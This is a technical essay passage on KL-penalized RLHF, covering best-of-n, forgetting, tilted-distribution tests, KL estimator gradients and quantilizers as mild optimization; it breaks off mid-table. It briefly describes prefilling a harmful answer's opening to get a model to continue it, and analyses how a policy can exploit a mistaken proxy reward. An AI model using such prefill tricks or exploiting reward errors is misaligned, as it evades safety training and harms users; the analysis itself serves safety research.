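The most promising defense of the KL penalty as a real limit on computation is that the KL divergence measures computational resources used elsewhere. The obvious place to look is training, where the system does its searching.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained a policy to imitate best-of-n, so that a single draw from the new policy is about as good as the best of n draws from the old one. They also proved that best-of-n is the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective with

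β = 1/(n − 1),

provided that the reward for a response is, apart from a small correction, the logarithm of the fraction of the reference's responses that it equals or beats. Best-of-2 corresponds to β = 1 and best-of-21 to β = 0.05. With this reward, β directly expresses a number of draws. With ordinary rewards there is no such fixed relationship.

Picking the best draw from each of 32 groups of 32, then the best of those 32, gives the same result as picking the best of 1,024 draws, so a developer can split the search between training and use. If training copies each stage perfectly, all the systems in this table give the same responses with the same probabilities.

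| System | Draws per answer | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with best-of-1,024 | 1,024 | up to 5.9 |
| Model trained to imitate best-of-32, then best-of-32 | 32 | the same |
| Model trained to imitate best-of-1,024 | 1 | the same |

Training offers better support for the computational reading. Sessa and colleagues propose imitating best-of-2 repeatedly, starting each round from the latest policy. Ten rounds give best-of-1,024. If every response is very unlikely, each round after the first few adds close to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence from the original model. If each round also takes about the same computation, the total computation grows roughly in proportion to the KL divergence. One objection to the logarithmic cost that Ortega and colleagues proposed was that the number of draws multiplies over stages instead of adding. That objection doesn't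 apply here, because training stores the result of each stage in the weights before the next one begins, so the draws add.

However, that depends on how the developer trains. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a single round of imitation is only as good as best-of-n from the starting model, so reaching best-of-1,024 in one round means making 1,024 draws for each example. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related method that needs n draws for every update, which can take a prohibitive amount of compute. The two routes end at the same policy and the same KL divergence, but one needs far more draws. A developer could also teach a model the one-in-a-billion refusal by showing it written examples, without any search.

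So the KL divergence can track the computation done in training if the policy improves in equal stages by sampling from itself. Even then, β sets only the size of each stage, and the number of stages determines the total computation. This computation is also done only once, however many questions the model later answers.

### Forgetting

Training a network on a new task often damages skills it already had. If keeping the network's outputs close to those of a reference model protected those skills, a KL penalty might stand for the limited capacity of the network's weights.

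Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions or using software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. At equal skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

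To find out why, they built a small version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network on pictures of handwritten digits and items of clothing. For the digits, the network only had to get odd or even right, so "8" counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4, and many different policies could be perfect at the task. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became on the clothing. For every training method, the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, predicted this forgetting. A curve fitted to the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the network's weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure.

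That divergence, KL(π0‖π), puts the reference first, which is the reverse of the order in the RLHF penalty. The penalty's order did almost as well, at 0.93. The 0.96 comes only from the small network, and the figure for the language models was 0.71. Lambert quotes 0.96 in a lecture without making this distinction.

Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which labels would make the small network perfectly accurate with the least possible divergence, and used them for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the divergence matters more than the training method.

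Their reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. They attribute the small divergence to the policy training on its own outputs, and prove that, under idealized conditions, such training ends at the perfect policy closest to the starting one. For example, if the starting policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the closest perfect policy is 4.6 nats away and keeps the correct solutions in their original proportions. Ordinary gradient steps favour correct solutions that are already more common, so real runs can end up further away. That preference is also one way entropy collapse can begin. Neither the idealized training nor the real runs include a KL penalty, so a small divergence is not evidence of one.

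Later tests found weaker links between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, which would explain only about 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. More divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. This is weak evidence because there were only six results for each combination of model and dataset. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left more of a 3-billion-parameter model's original circuits (groups of components that work together on a task) intact, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

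*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. It proves a limit on how much performance a model can lose on an old task, which depends on the KL divergence measured on text from that task. A penalty on new-task text helps only if the two kinds of text are similar. A penalty on maths prompts, for instance, might do little to protect a model's French.

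Forgetting comes from a real limit, since one set of weights has to hold both old and new skills. That limit is on storage, not on the number of steps a network takes to answer. To work within it, a developer needs examples from the old task.

### Generalization

KL terms also appear in theorems about how well results on a sample carry over to new cases. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove one for RLHF. Suppose a developer tests a policy on n prompts. The gap between the measured score and the true one includes a sampling error whose limit is proportional to

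√[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ)) / 2n],

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Here P and Q are distributions over the network's *weights*, not its responses. P describes which weights the developer considered likely before seeing the test prompts, and Q describes the choice made afterwards. If the developer picks the best of 100 saved versions of a model, KL(Q‖P) is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. With δ = 0.05, keeping the same guarantee then takes about 1.9 times as many prompts. These nats have a definite price, and the developer pays it in prompts.

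The theorem multiplies the reward model's error by a separate factor that depends on the distance between the policy's responses and the reference's. If the prompts stay the same, this factor is the square root of the average of (π/π0)² over the reference's responses. In the three-response example, it is 1.2 at β = 1 and 8.4 at β = 0.25. If the reward model's typical error is 0.05 points on the reference's own responses, the estimate of the policy's average reward could be off by up to 0.06 points at β = 1 and 0.42 at β = 0.25. To use the smaller β safely, a developer needs a better reward model, which usually means more human judgments. This fits the insurance reading of the penalty better than the computational one.

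Leibfried and Braun (2016), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*, treated either each artificial neuron or the whole network as a decision maker with limited computational resources, and penalized it for the information that its output carried about its input. In the resulting training rule, the penalty worked as a regularizer on the weights. On handwritten digits, it prevented overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones) about as well as established techniques such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. Although the theory describes the penalty as a limit on computation, the network does the same arithmetic per picture with or without it.

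### Bits from the senses

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, limited something different, the amount of information an agent takes in from its observations. An encoder network turns each observation s into a short internal code z, and the agent acts on the code alone. A second network predicts the next code from the current code and action. At each step the agent loses

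λ [ln φ(z|s) − ln m(z|previous z, previous action)],

where φ is the encoder's probability for the code and m is the prediction's. On average this is a KL penalty, with the agent's own prediction as the reference. If the agent predicts its next observation perfectly, looking at it costs nothing.

The penalty changes where the agent goes as well as what information it uses. In a driving simulation, agents with a small information budget overtook fewer cars and kept a greater distance from the car in front. Agents used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and could avoid this by staying more than 30 metres back. On a simulated walking robot with a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, the method scored 3,562, against 1,978 for the next best method. Policies with small budgets also performed better when observations were missing. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an agent that takes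 in C nats over an episode would lose at most a fraction √(C/2) of the maximum possible score if it acted on predictions alone. At C = 0.02, that is 10%.

This is a limit on communication, as in policy compression. The encoder still has to process the whole observation to choose which few bits to pass on, so a smaller budget does not reduce its arithmetic. In one comparison, an agent with a budget of 10 bits used 10 of the 50 coordinates in its code, and one with a budget of 0.3 bits used 2, but neither network was smaller. Training also requires an extra network to make the predictions.

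The method sets λ to the Lagrange multiplier on the agent's bit budget. For a robot whose camera sends images over a slow radio link, that budget could describe a real limit of the machine. A faster link would then lower λ, but a faster processor would not change it.

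## Do KL-regularized language models behave like reward-tilted copies of their reference?

However we interpret the KL penalty, the penalized objective has the same optimum. This is the reward-tilted distribution, which multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Training may never reach this optimum, and if it doesn't, we can learn little about the trained model from the β used in training, whatever we take β to represent. The formula is hard to check because rescaling requires Z, a sum over every possible response.

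### A task with only a few answers

The physicists Song and Zhu kept the sum short in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* by giving a language model few choices. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, as the planner in two simple agents. The first agent tests whether an office assistant obeys malicious instructions, and the planner picks which of eight test cases to run next. The second checks the solution to a heat-flow problem, and the planner picks the next of 12 steps. The steps form a ring, and the planner can move only to the two nearest on either side. The prompt gives the current state and a lettered list of options, and the model replies with a letter. Each state has a fixed reward between 0 and 1 for moving there, which is not in the prompt.

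Replies that pick the same option earn the same reward regardless of wording, so the optimum keeps them in their original proportions to one another, and the tilted formula applies directly to the options. For each state, Z has seven terms in the first task and four in the second. Song and Zhu estimated the reference probabilities by drawing 4,096 replies from every state before training, and repeated the measurement after each of eight training rounds.

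The KL coefficient was 0.375, and each round used the policy from the end of the previous round as its reference. If every round had reached its optimum, the tilts would have combined, and after eight rounds the model would have matched the original tilted at β = 0.375/8, or about 0.047. The model moved much less than that, and the β that fit its measured probabilities was 3.04 times the nominal value in the first task and 3.45 times in the second. With this one correction per task, the formula predicts how much the probability of every move should have changed during training. The predicted changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.76 in the first task and 0.89 in the second, so a straight-line fit would account for about 58% and 79% of the variation.

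A threefold change in β can change behaviour substantially. One state in the first task offers seven options with rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the untrained model chose evenly among them, the optimal policy at β = 0.047 would pick the best option 99% of the time. At three times that β, that would fall to 71%.

To find the factor, Song and Zhu used an identity that holds between any two tilted copies of the same reference:

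KL(π1‖π2) + KL(π2‖π1) = (1/β1 − 1/β2)(R1 − R2),

where R1 and R2 are the two policies' average rewards. In the three-response example, the β = 1 policy diverges from the reference by 0.12 nats in one direction and 0.09 in the other. Their sum, 0.21, is also the gain in reward, from 0.11 to 0.32. (The reference counts as a tilted copy with 1/β = 0.) Song and Zhu calculated both sides for every pair of rounds and took the factor from the slope of the best line through the origin.

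Any training method that raises the reward will move probability towards better options, so a correlation of 0.76 is only moderate evidence for this particular formula. Song and Zhu's other checks are harder to pass by accident. Under the formula, the average reward approaches its maximum and the entropy approaches its minimum as β falls, and a single constant governs both curves. For one state in the first task, they fitted only that constant and took everything else from the task's definition and the factor already found. Both curves matched the measurements at small β but diverged from them at larger β, where the approximation no longer applies.

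The other check compares how often the model moves from one state to another with how often it moves back. As β approaches zero, the formula gives each state a score equal to its own reward plus the best reward reachable from it. The difference between two states' scores determines how much more often the model moves in one direction than the other. Song and Zhu estimated the scores from the observed moves, without using the rewards. After the last round, their estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the theoretical scores in the first task and 0.61 in the second.

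The tilt weakened outside the task the model was trained on. When Song and Zhu gave the model six reworded or re-themed versions of the first task, its choices shifted in the same direction but by less. On the second task, a model trained on the first behaved almost exactly as it had before training. The replies were also single letters, with rewards that depended only on the letter, so the result might not carry over to long answers scored by a learned reward model.

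### Training that stops short

The factor of three came from unfinished training. Song and Zhu trained further models on the first task with coefficients from 0.2 to 5. For coefficients of 1.5 or more, the factor was close to 1, because the optimum lay near the starting point and four training steps per round were enough to reach it. With the coefficient kept at 0.375, the factor also came close to 1 when they multiplied the learning rate (the size of each step) times the number of steps per round by eight.

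With a weak penalty, the amount of training can matter more than the coefficient. In the main runs, full training would have added 1/0.375, or 2.67, to 1/β in each round, but the actual training added about 0.88. This real network therefore shows the pattern that the idealized calculation for a run that stops early would suggest.

The factor that raised β depended on the learning rate as well as the number of steps. A developer can double the learning rate without using more computation, at least until training becomes unstable. The effective β measures how far training got, which depends only partly on computation, so a defender of the computational reading can't attribute the increase in β to scarce computation alone.

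### Predicting a model nobody has trained

The formula also relates models trained with different values of β, and this allows a test on ordinary text. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from a reference π0 and a model π_β trained with coefficient β. If π_β is the exact optimum, the ratio π_β/π0 already contains the reward. Raising the ratio to a power λ gives the optimum for the coefficient β/λ:

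π_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π0(y) [π_β(y)/π0(y)]^λ.

In the three-response example, the β = 1 policy multiplies the reference probabilities by 0.82, 2.23 and 6.06. The β = 0.5 row of the table can be calculated from these multipliers without using the rewards. Multiplying the reference probabilities by the squared multipliers and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26.

For real text, rescaling again requires a sum over all responses, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time. Each model produces a logit for every possible next token, a number that becomes the token's probability after exponentiation and rescaling. The mixed model uses

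λ × (trained logit) + (1 − λ) × (reference logit).

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, and λ = 1 gives the trained model. Values above 1 extrapolate to a smaller β than the one used in training.

Working token by token introduces an error because the mixture ignores how the rest of the response might turn out. In the earlier example, where the reference begins with word A or word B, the exact policy begins with the better word, B, 81% of the time at β = 0.25 and 61% at β = 0.5. If we start from the β = 0.25 policy, the mixture chooses B 67% of the time at λ = 0.5, where the exact answer is 61%, and 94% of the time at λ = 2, where the exact answer is 91%.

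Liu and colleagues compared mixtures with models they retrained from scratch. In a toy task that rewarded summaries of between 40 and 50 tokens, both kinds of model earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. They then trained a model with β = 0.1 to summarize Reddit posts, and used mixing to predict its behaviour at six values of β from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger language model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained models generally did about equally well, and both did better at a smaller β than 0.1.

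The two kinds of model agreed less on how often they gave more probability per token to the summary that people preferred. They were close for small λ, but the gap widened as λ rose above 1. Samples at high λ also became garbled, with misspelled and run-together words.

The method also produced one useful prediction. For Zephyr-7b, a chat model trained at β = 0.1, mixtures with λ = 0.5 scored almost as well on a chat benchmark as the original. Liu and colleagues therefore expected retraining at β = 0.2 to leave the model's chat ability intact and preserve more of its mathematical ability. The retrained model scored 7.23 on the chat benchmark, against 7.37 for the original, and did better at maths.

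*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested extrapolation on newer models, comparing mixtures at λ = 2 with models fully trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. For models with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, the mixtures won 28.6% and 36.5% of length-adjusted comparisons on one benchmark, against 20.2% and 25.2% for the fully trained models. Results for two smaller models were mixed. The gains suggest that DPO left the larger models short of the best point on the path, though they don't prove that the mixtures match models trained at half the β.

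In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model for 200 steps to imitate mixtures of its original version and DeepScaleR, a version that others had trained further by reinforcement learning. As λ rose from 0.5 to 10, the cut in the model's reasoning length grew from 17% to 51%. Its accuracy on a maths competition rose from 30% to 41% at λ = 1.5, then fell back to 30% at λ = 10. In the theory of Ortega and colleagues, an agent with a smaller β deliberates more. But this model did less computation per answer as its effective β fell, because DeepScaleR had learned to reason more briefly and the mixtures exaggerated that change.

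A mixture also takes two forward passes per token, one through each network, whatever β it imitates.

### Measuring the distance to the optimum

It would be better to measure directly how far a model is from the tilted distribution. The expression J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*) shows how. Rearranged, it reads

KL(π‖π*) = ln Z − J(π)/β.

We can estimate J by sampling from the trained model and averaging the reward minus the penalty. Estimating ln Z is harder. Drawing responses from the reference, averaging exp(reward/β) and taking the logarithm gives a result that is too low on average, because a small sample tends to miss the rare responses that contribute most. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, ln Z is 3.57, but an estimate from ten draws falls below 2 about 70% of the time. Such a low estimate would make a model far from its target look close to it.

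In 2024, Stephen Zhao and colleagues developed a way to bound the error from both sides, using a method called twisted sequential Monte Carlo. A program writes many responses in parallel and, as they grow, drops the unpromising ones and copies the promising ones. It chooses between them using a learned "twist" function that estimates Z(h), the weighted sum over all the ways to finish the text so far. Samples from the program give a lower bound on ln Z. If at least one sample comes exactly from the tilted distribution, the estimate is too high on average instead of too low, which gives an upper bound. Together the bounds give a range for the model's distance from its target, in either direction of the KL divergence. The upper bound is available only for targets that can be sampled exactly by other means, such as rejection sampling, which is feasible only when the tilt is mild.

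An easier check is to plot reward against the square root of the KL divergence. The tilted formula predicts a straight line when rewards are normally distributed, and Bai and colleagues found one in 2022. This is weak evidence for the formula, though, because almost any training produces such a line at first. If training changes a network's weights by a small amount ε, the reward changes in proportion to ε and the KL divergence in proportion to ε², so the change in reward is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

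The slope of reward against √KL is more informative. With normally distributed rewards of standard deviation σ, the tilted policy's reward rises by σ√2 for each unit of √KL, which is the most any policy can achieve. If a trained model has half that slope, it has moved four times as far from its reference, in nats, as it needed to for the same reward.

The line depends on the rewards being close to normally distributed. In the three-response example, σ is 0.34, so the rule predicts a gain of 0.93 for the 3.67 nats at β = 0.25, but the tilted policy gains 1.70. The identity Song and Zhu used holds for any distribution of rewards, so it is a better test where researchers can estimate the KL divergence in both directions.

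### Lost variety

Language models' responses usually become less varied after RLHF. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drew ten responses to each of 2,000 prompts from models before and after training. For a model with 2 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts, the share of distinct phrases fell from 0.40 to 0.21, and the average similarity in meaning between its summaries rose from 0.54 to 0.70. One 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions was a partial exception. It used slightly more distinct phrases after RLHF, but its responses were less varied on the other measures.

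Some of this loss comes from the objective itself. *KL Regularized RL is designed to mode collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that loses variety has correctly optimized the objective its developers chose. A small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose two styles of summary are equally common under the reference and earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. At β = 0.05, the optimal model uses the first style 88% of the time. If the rewards differed by 0.5, it would use the better style more than 99.99% of the time.

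If so, a larger β should restore variety, but the evidence conflicts. When Sun and colleagues raised β from 0.05 to 0.075, the outputs of their 2-billion-parameter model became more varied and earned less reward. In a 2024 study of summarization, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that a larger penalty lowered both the reward and the variety of responses to a single prompt.

The formula allows variety to fall as β rises, so Kirk's result need not contradict it. In the three-response example, the reference has an entropy of 0.36 nats because it gives its most common response 90% of the time. As β decreases, tilting first spreads probability out, and the entropy reaches 1.08 nats at β = 0.5 before falling to 0.52 at β = 0.25. Between β = 0.5 and β = 1, a larger penalty therefore means less variety. This may not be what happened to Kirk's models, which were less varied than their reference, but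 it means neither result can settle whether trained models follow the formula.

Sun and colleagues also added a reward for curiosity. A small network learns to predict how the text's internal representation will change with the next token, and the model earns a bonus when the network is wrong about a token that was not the model's top choice. On the Reddit task, this raised the 2-billion-parameter model's share of distinct phrases from 0.21 to 0.28 and its score from the reward model from 0.90 to 0.95. Ordinary RLHF therefore removes some variety that the model could keep without losing reward. This alone does not show that ordinary training missed its optimum, since the more varied model could be further from the reference.

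### Minority preferences

Tilting can also distort the split of opinion among labelers. Suppose 70% of them prefer response A to response B. A reward model that fits their preferences perfectly scores A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. One might want the trained model to give A 70% of the time. The exact optimum does so if β = 1 and the reference gives the two responses equal probability, but most other combinations of β and reference produce a different percentage.

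| Reference's probability for A | β | Tilted probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 70% |
| 10% | 1 | 21% |
| 90% | 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 97% |
| 50% | 0.05 | more than 99.9999% |

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the model almost completely ignores the minority's preference. They showed that it follows from the objective itself, because the proportions depend on the reference and β as well as the reward. A model that collapses in this way therefore fits the tilted formula but not the preferences of the people it learned from. If an entropy bonus at temperature 1 replaced the KL penalty, the optimum would match the labelers' 70%, but the reference would no longer pull the model towards ordinary text.

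### Changes in the first few tokens

The soft Bellman equation given earlier implies that the optimal policy's log-probability for a token differs from the reference's by (Q − V)/β, where Q is the value of continuing with that token and V is the value before choosing. Brown, Wells and colleagues built this relation into a training method in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), so that the network's probabilities follow it by construction. They tested the method on summarization and dialogue with a 1-billion-parameter model. It optimized the penalized objective about as well as PPO, with the same computation per update.

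According to the formula, a token's probability should change only where the choice of token affects how the response turns out. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training changes models mostly in the first few tokens of a response. The formula partly explains this, because a reply to a harmful request that begins with an apology will almost certainly be a refusal, so later tokens have little effect on the reward.

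Qi and colleagues also found that supplying the opening words of a harmful answer can often get the model to continue it. The exact optimum would behave differently. Suppose the reference opens with a refusal 10% of the time, and after any other opening has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking off to refuse. A refusal earns 1 and anything else earns 0. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the weight of a refusal by exp(10), about 22,000. The exact optimum then opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time, and when given a compliant opening, it still breaks off to refuse 69% of the time.

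Training barely rewards this second behaviour. The model learns from its own responses, and after a little training only about one in 800 of them would begin by complying. A model that refused at the start just as often but never learned to break off would score only about 0.00015 points below the optimum. So a trained model can be extremely close to the tilted distribution in KL divergence and still behave quite differently on text it would rarely write itself.

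### Penalties that do not optimize the KL divergence

Sometimes the program does not apply the penalty that its developers describe. It never calculates the full KL divergence for a response. It estimates the divergence from the tokens the model happened to sample, using the ratio w = π/π0 of each token's two probabilities. John Schulman described three estimators in 2020:

- k1 = ln w
- k2 = (ln w)²/2
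- k3 = 1/w + ln w − 1

The estimators k1 and k3 both equal the KL divergence when averaged over the policy's own tokens. Developers often prefer k3 because it is never negative. But training uses an estimator's gradient, the direction in which to change the network, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient.

If the estimator is a term in the loss, which training minimizes, it gives each sampled token a push, and a positive push makes the token less likely. For a single token, the correct push is ln w.

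| Term in the loss | Push on a sampled token | Token raised from 1% to 50% | Token lowered from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k2 | ln w | 3.9 | −3.9 |
| k3 | 1 − 1/w | 0.98 | −49 |

With k1, the push is the same for every token, and such pushes cancel on average because the probabilities must add up to one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) concludes that k1 in the loss is equivalent to having no penalty. With k3, the push on a token that the policy has made more common never exceeds 1, however far the policy has moved from the reference. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses k3, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that its penalty "barely regularizes despite a reasonable β".

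For a one-token answer, the average push from k3 is the gradient of KL(π0‖π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. A model trained to the optimum of that objective would not be a reward-tilted copy. Its probabilities would follow

π(y) = β π0(y) / (μ − r(y)),

where μ is the constant that makes them add up to 1. In the three-response example with β = 0.25, this gives 0.11, 0.02 and 0.87, while the tilted distribution gives 0.03, 0.14 and 0.84. At β = 0.05, it still gives the worst response about 2% of the time, and the tilted distribution almost never does.

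Kezhao Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, argue for choosing KL terms by their gradients. Zhang and colleagues also derive the weights each version of the term needs when an older copy of the policy generated the responses.

*A Comedy of Estimators* and *What Broke & Why* recommend subtracting k1 from the reward instead, which gives the correct gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the choice between the reward and the loss matters for long responses. An early token affects which tokens follow, and therefore how far the rest of the response departs from the reference. A KL term in the loss penalizes each token only for its own departure, while the correct gradient also penalizes it for every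 later one.

Yao and colleagues found that subtracting the KL estimate k1 from the reward made GRPO training collapse for models of 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. They attribute this to how GRPO scores responses. It draws a group of responses to each prompt and measures how many standard deviations each reward is above the group's average. Including the penalty in the reward distorts both the average and the standard deviation. They therefore score the responses first and then subtract the penalty, including the part for later tokens.

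The scoring also changes the objective. If a response earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance of a correct answer, Yao and colleagues show that GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so each prompt has its own effective coefficient, β√(p(1 − p)). This is half of β on a prompt the model gets right half the time, and about a tenth of β on one it gets right 99% of the time. Even if the penalty is calculated correctly, the optimum is a tilted copy with a different effective β for each prompt, and the penalty weakens as the model gets closer to always solving a problem.

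Song and Zhu avoided both difficulties by subtracting k1 from the reward and not dividing by the standard deviation. Their test therefore shows that the formula can describe a model whose training optimizes the stated objective, but it isn't evidence about models trained with the common GRPO settings.

### When β is zero

Many recent training recipes have no KL penalty, so the formula doesn't determine a single policy. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the tilted distribution keeps only the highest-reward responses, in the same relative proportions as the reference. At exactly zero, any policy that always earns the highest reward is optimal, and which one the model reaches depends on the path of training.

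That path need not follow the tilted copies. In the three-response example, if training adjusts the three logits directly by following the gradient of the average reward, the first step changes the logits of the common, uncommon and rare responses in the proportions −0.10, 0.08 and 0.02. Tilting would raise the rare response's logit twice as much as the uncommon one's, because its reward is twice as large, but the gradient raises it only a quarter as much, because the model rarely samples it. Stopping early in a run without a penalty can therefore neglect rare but excellent responses that a tilted copy with the same average reward would favour. Real networks share weights between responses, so the distortion may be larger or smaller. Song and Zhu's results do not cover this case, because their smallest coefficient was 0.2.

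We can still call the finished model a tilted copy of its reference, but only in the trivial sense that every policy π is optimal for some reward, namely β ln(π/π0) for any β we choose. The formula predicts the model's behavior only if we know the reward beforehand. Because any model can be written as a tilted copy, a developer can mix the logits of any two models, including one trained without a penalty, although the result may then correspond to no particular β.

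The effect of leaving out the KL penalty varied with model size. Yao and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of 16 attempts solved a problem, on six sets of maths problems. For the 30-billion-parameter model, GRPO without a penalty beat GRPO with the usual k3 penalty on all six. For the 4-billion-parameter model the usual penalty won on all six, and for the 1.7-billion-parameter model each won three. For the largest model, their corrected penalty beat both alternatives on every set, reaching 64% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 53% without a penalty and 51% with the usual one. The usual penalty hurt the largest model because of how it is calculated, so a developer who compared it only with no penalty would wrongly conclude that the penalty itself hurts.

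## Does the penalty make an agent a mild optimizer?

The reward used in training is usually a proxy for the true reward, which is what the designers wanted to measure. An agent that maximizes the proxy may find outputs that score well only because of errors in the proxy. Some AI safety researchers therefore favour mild optimization, in which an agent pursues its goal with deliberately limited force to avoid extreme and harmful solutions. A KL penalty also restrains an agent, but it limits a different quantity from the one that matters most for safety.

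### What a quantilizer guarantees

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a mild agent called a quantilizer. Instead of taking the best output, it picks at random from the best fraction q of a reference distribution. To build one, sort all outputs by reward and go down the list until their reference probabilities add up to q. The quantilizer's policy is

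π_q(y) = π0(y)/q for the outputs on that part of the list, and 0 for all others.

If the last output would take the total past q, the quantilizer counts only part of its probability. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), one possible reference is a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them.

No output can become more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the reference. Now let c(y) be the harm an output does, which is zero or more and which nobody needs to know. Multiplying π_q(y) ≤ π0(y)/q by c(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

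Σ π_q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(y) c(y).

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times what the reference would cause. The reward does not appear in the proof, so the guarantee holds however wrong the reward is.

In the three-response example, the best tenth of the reference consists of the rare response and the uncommon one. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives the rare response 10% of the time and the uncommon one 90%. This is the same policy as the cut-off plan described earlier, with an average reward of 1.1 and a KL divergence of 2.30 nats. The tilted policy at that divergence earns about 1.4, but it makes the rare response 56 times as likely as under the reference, compared with ten times for the quantilizer.

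Taylor showed that no policy with the same cap on the ratio π/π0 earns more than the quantilizer. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why. The quantilizer gives the best output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, and this is how to earn the most under a cap. The cap is also necessary, because if all the harm might come from a single output that nobody has identified, only a limit on every output's ratio can limit the harm.

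The cap limits good outputs as well as bad ones. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in a hundred. The guarantee also depends on how safe the reference is. If the reference causes a disaster once in a thousand uses, the same quantilizer could cause one as often as once in a hundred.

MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and when the agent makes repeated decisions. An agent that quantilizes ten successive decisions with q = 0.1 can make some sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times more likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to agents that act over many steps, under an assumption about how harms at different steps relate, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy.

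An older objection to modest goals is that an agent satisfied with a good-enough result might build a powerful maximizer to get it. A quantilizer avoids this if actions that delegate decisions in that way almost never occur in its reference distribution.

Some people who work on AI alignment regard the KL penalty as a more elegant form of quantilization. Both methods start from a reasonably safe distribution and improve on it by a limited amount. They say developers adopted mild optimization by accident, because models wrote nonsense without the penalty. Their comparison of the two methods is weaker than this history, which is partly right. Ziegler and colleagues did want to keep text coherent, but Ouyang and colleagues also wanted to limit over-optimization.

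### A rare output with a mistaken reward

We can add a fourth output to the three-response example, one that the reference produces one time in a million. Its reward is mistakenly set to 50, but it does serious harm, and its true value on the same scale is −1,000.

At β = 1, tilting multiplies the harmful output's weight by e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, so the optimal policy produces it practically every time. The KL divergence is then ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, so the penalty reduces the reward from 50 to 36.2, still far more than any honest response can receive. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 produces the harmful output at most once in 100,000 times.

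A larger β makes the harmful output less likely, but it also removes almost all the gain on the other three responses. Holding the harmful output's probability to one in 100,000 takes a β of about 22, and the tilted policy then earns 0.115 on the other responses, compared with 0.110 for the reference and 1.1 for the quantilizer. Counting the harm, the best β (about 58) improves the true average by less than 0.001, while the quantilizer improves it by 0.98. A mistaken reward much smaller than 50 can also cause this problem. At β = 0.05, a reward of about 2.5 would make the harmful output as likely as all the others together, and the best honest response earns 2.

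Replacing the fixed β with a fixed KL budget does not prevent the harmful output. If the developer allows 2.30 nats, the divergence of the quantilizer, the optimal policy gives the harmful output about 20% of the time. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when the policy raises one output far above its reference probability, as long as the policy gives that output only part of the time. Even an output with a reference probability of one in a trillion could reach nearly 10% within the same budget.

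The table compares four ways of measuring how far a policy has moved. For each measure, it sets the limit at the quantilizer's own value and shows how often a policy within that limit could give a one-in-a-million output.

| Measure of distance | Value for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 | Highest possible probability of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio π/π0 | 10 | 0.001% |
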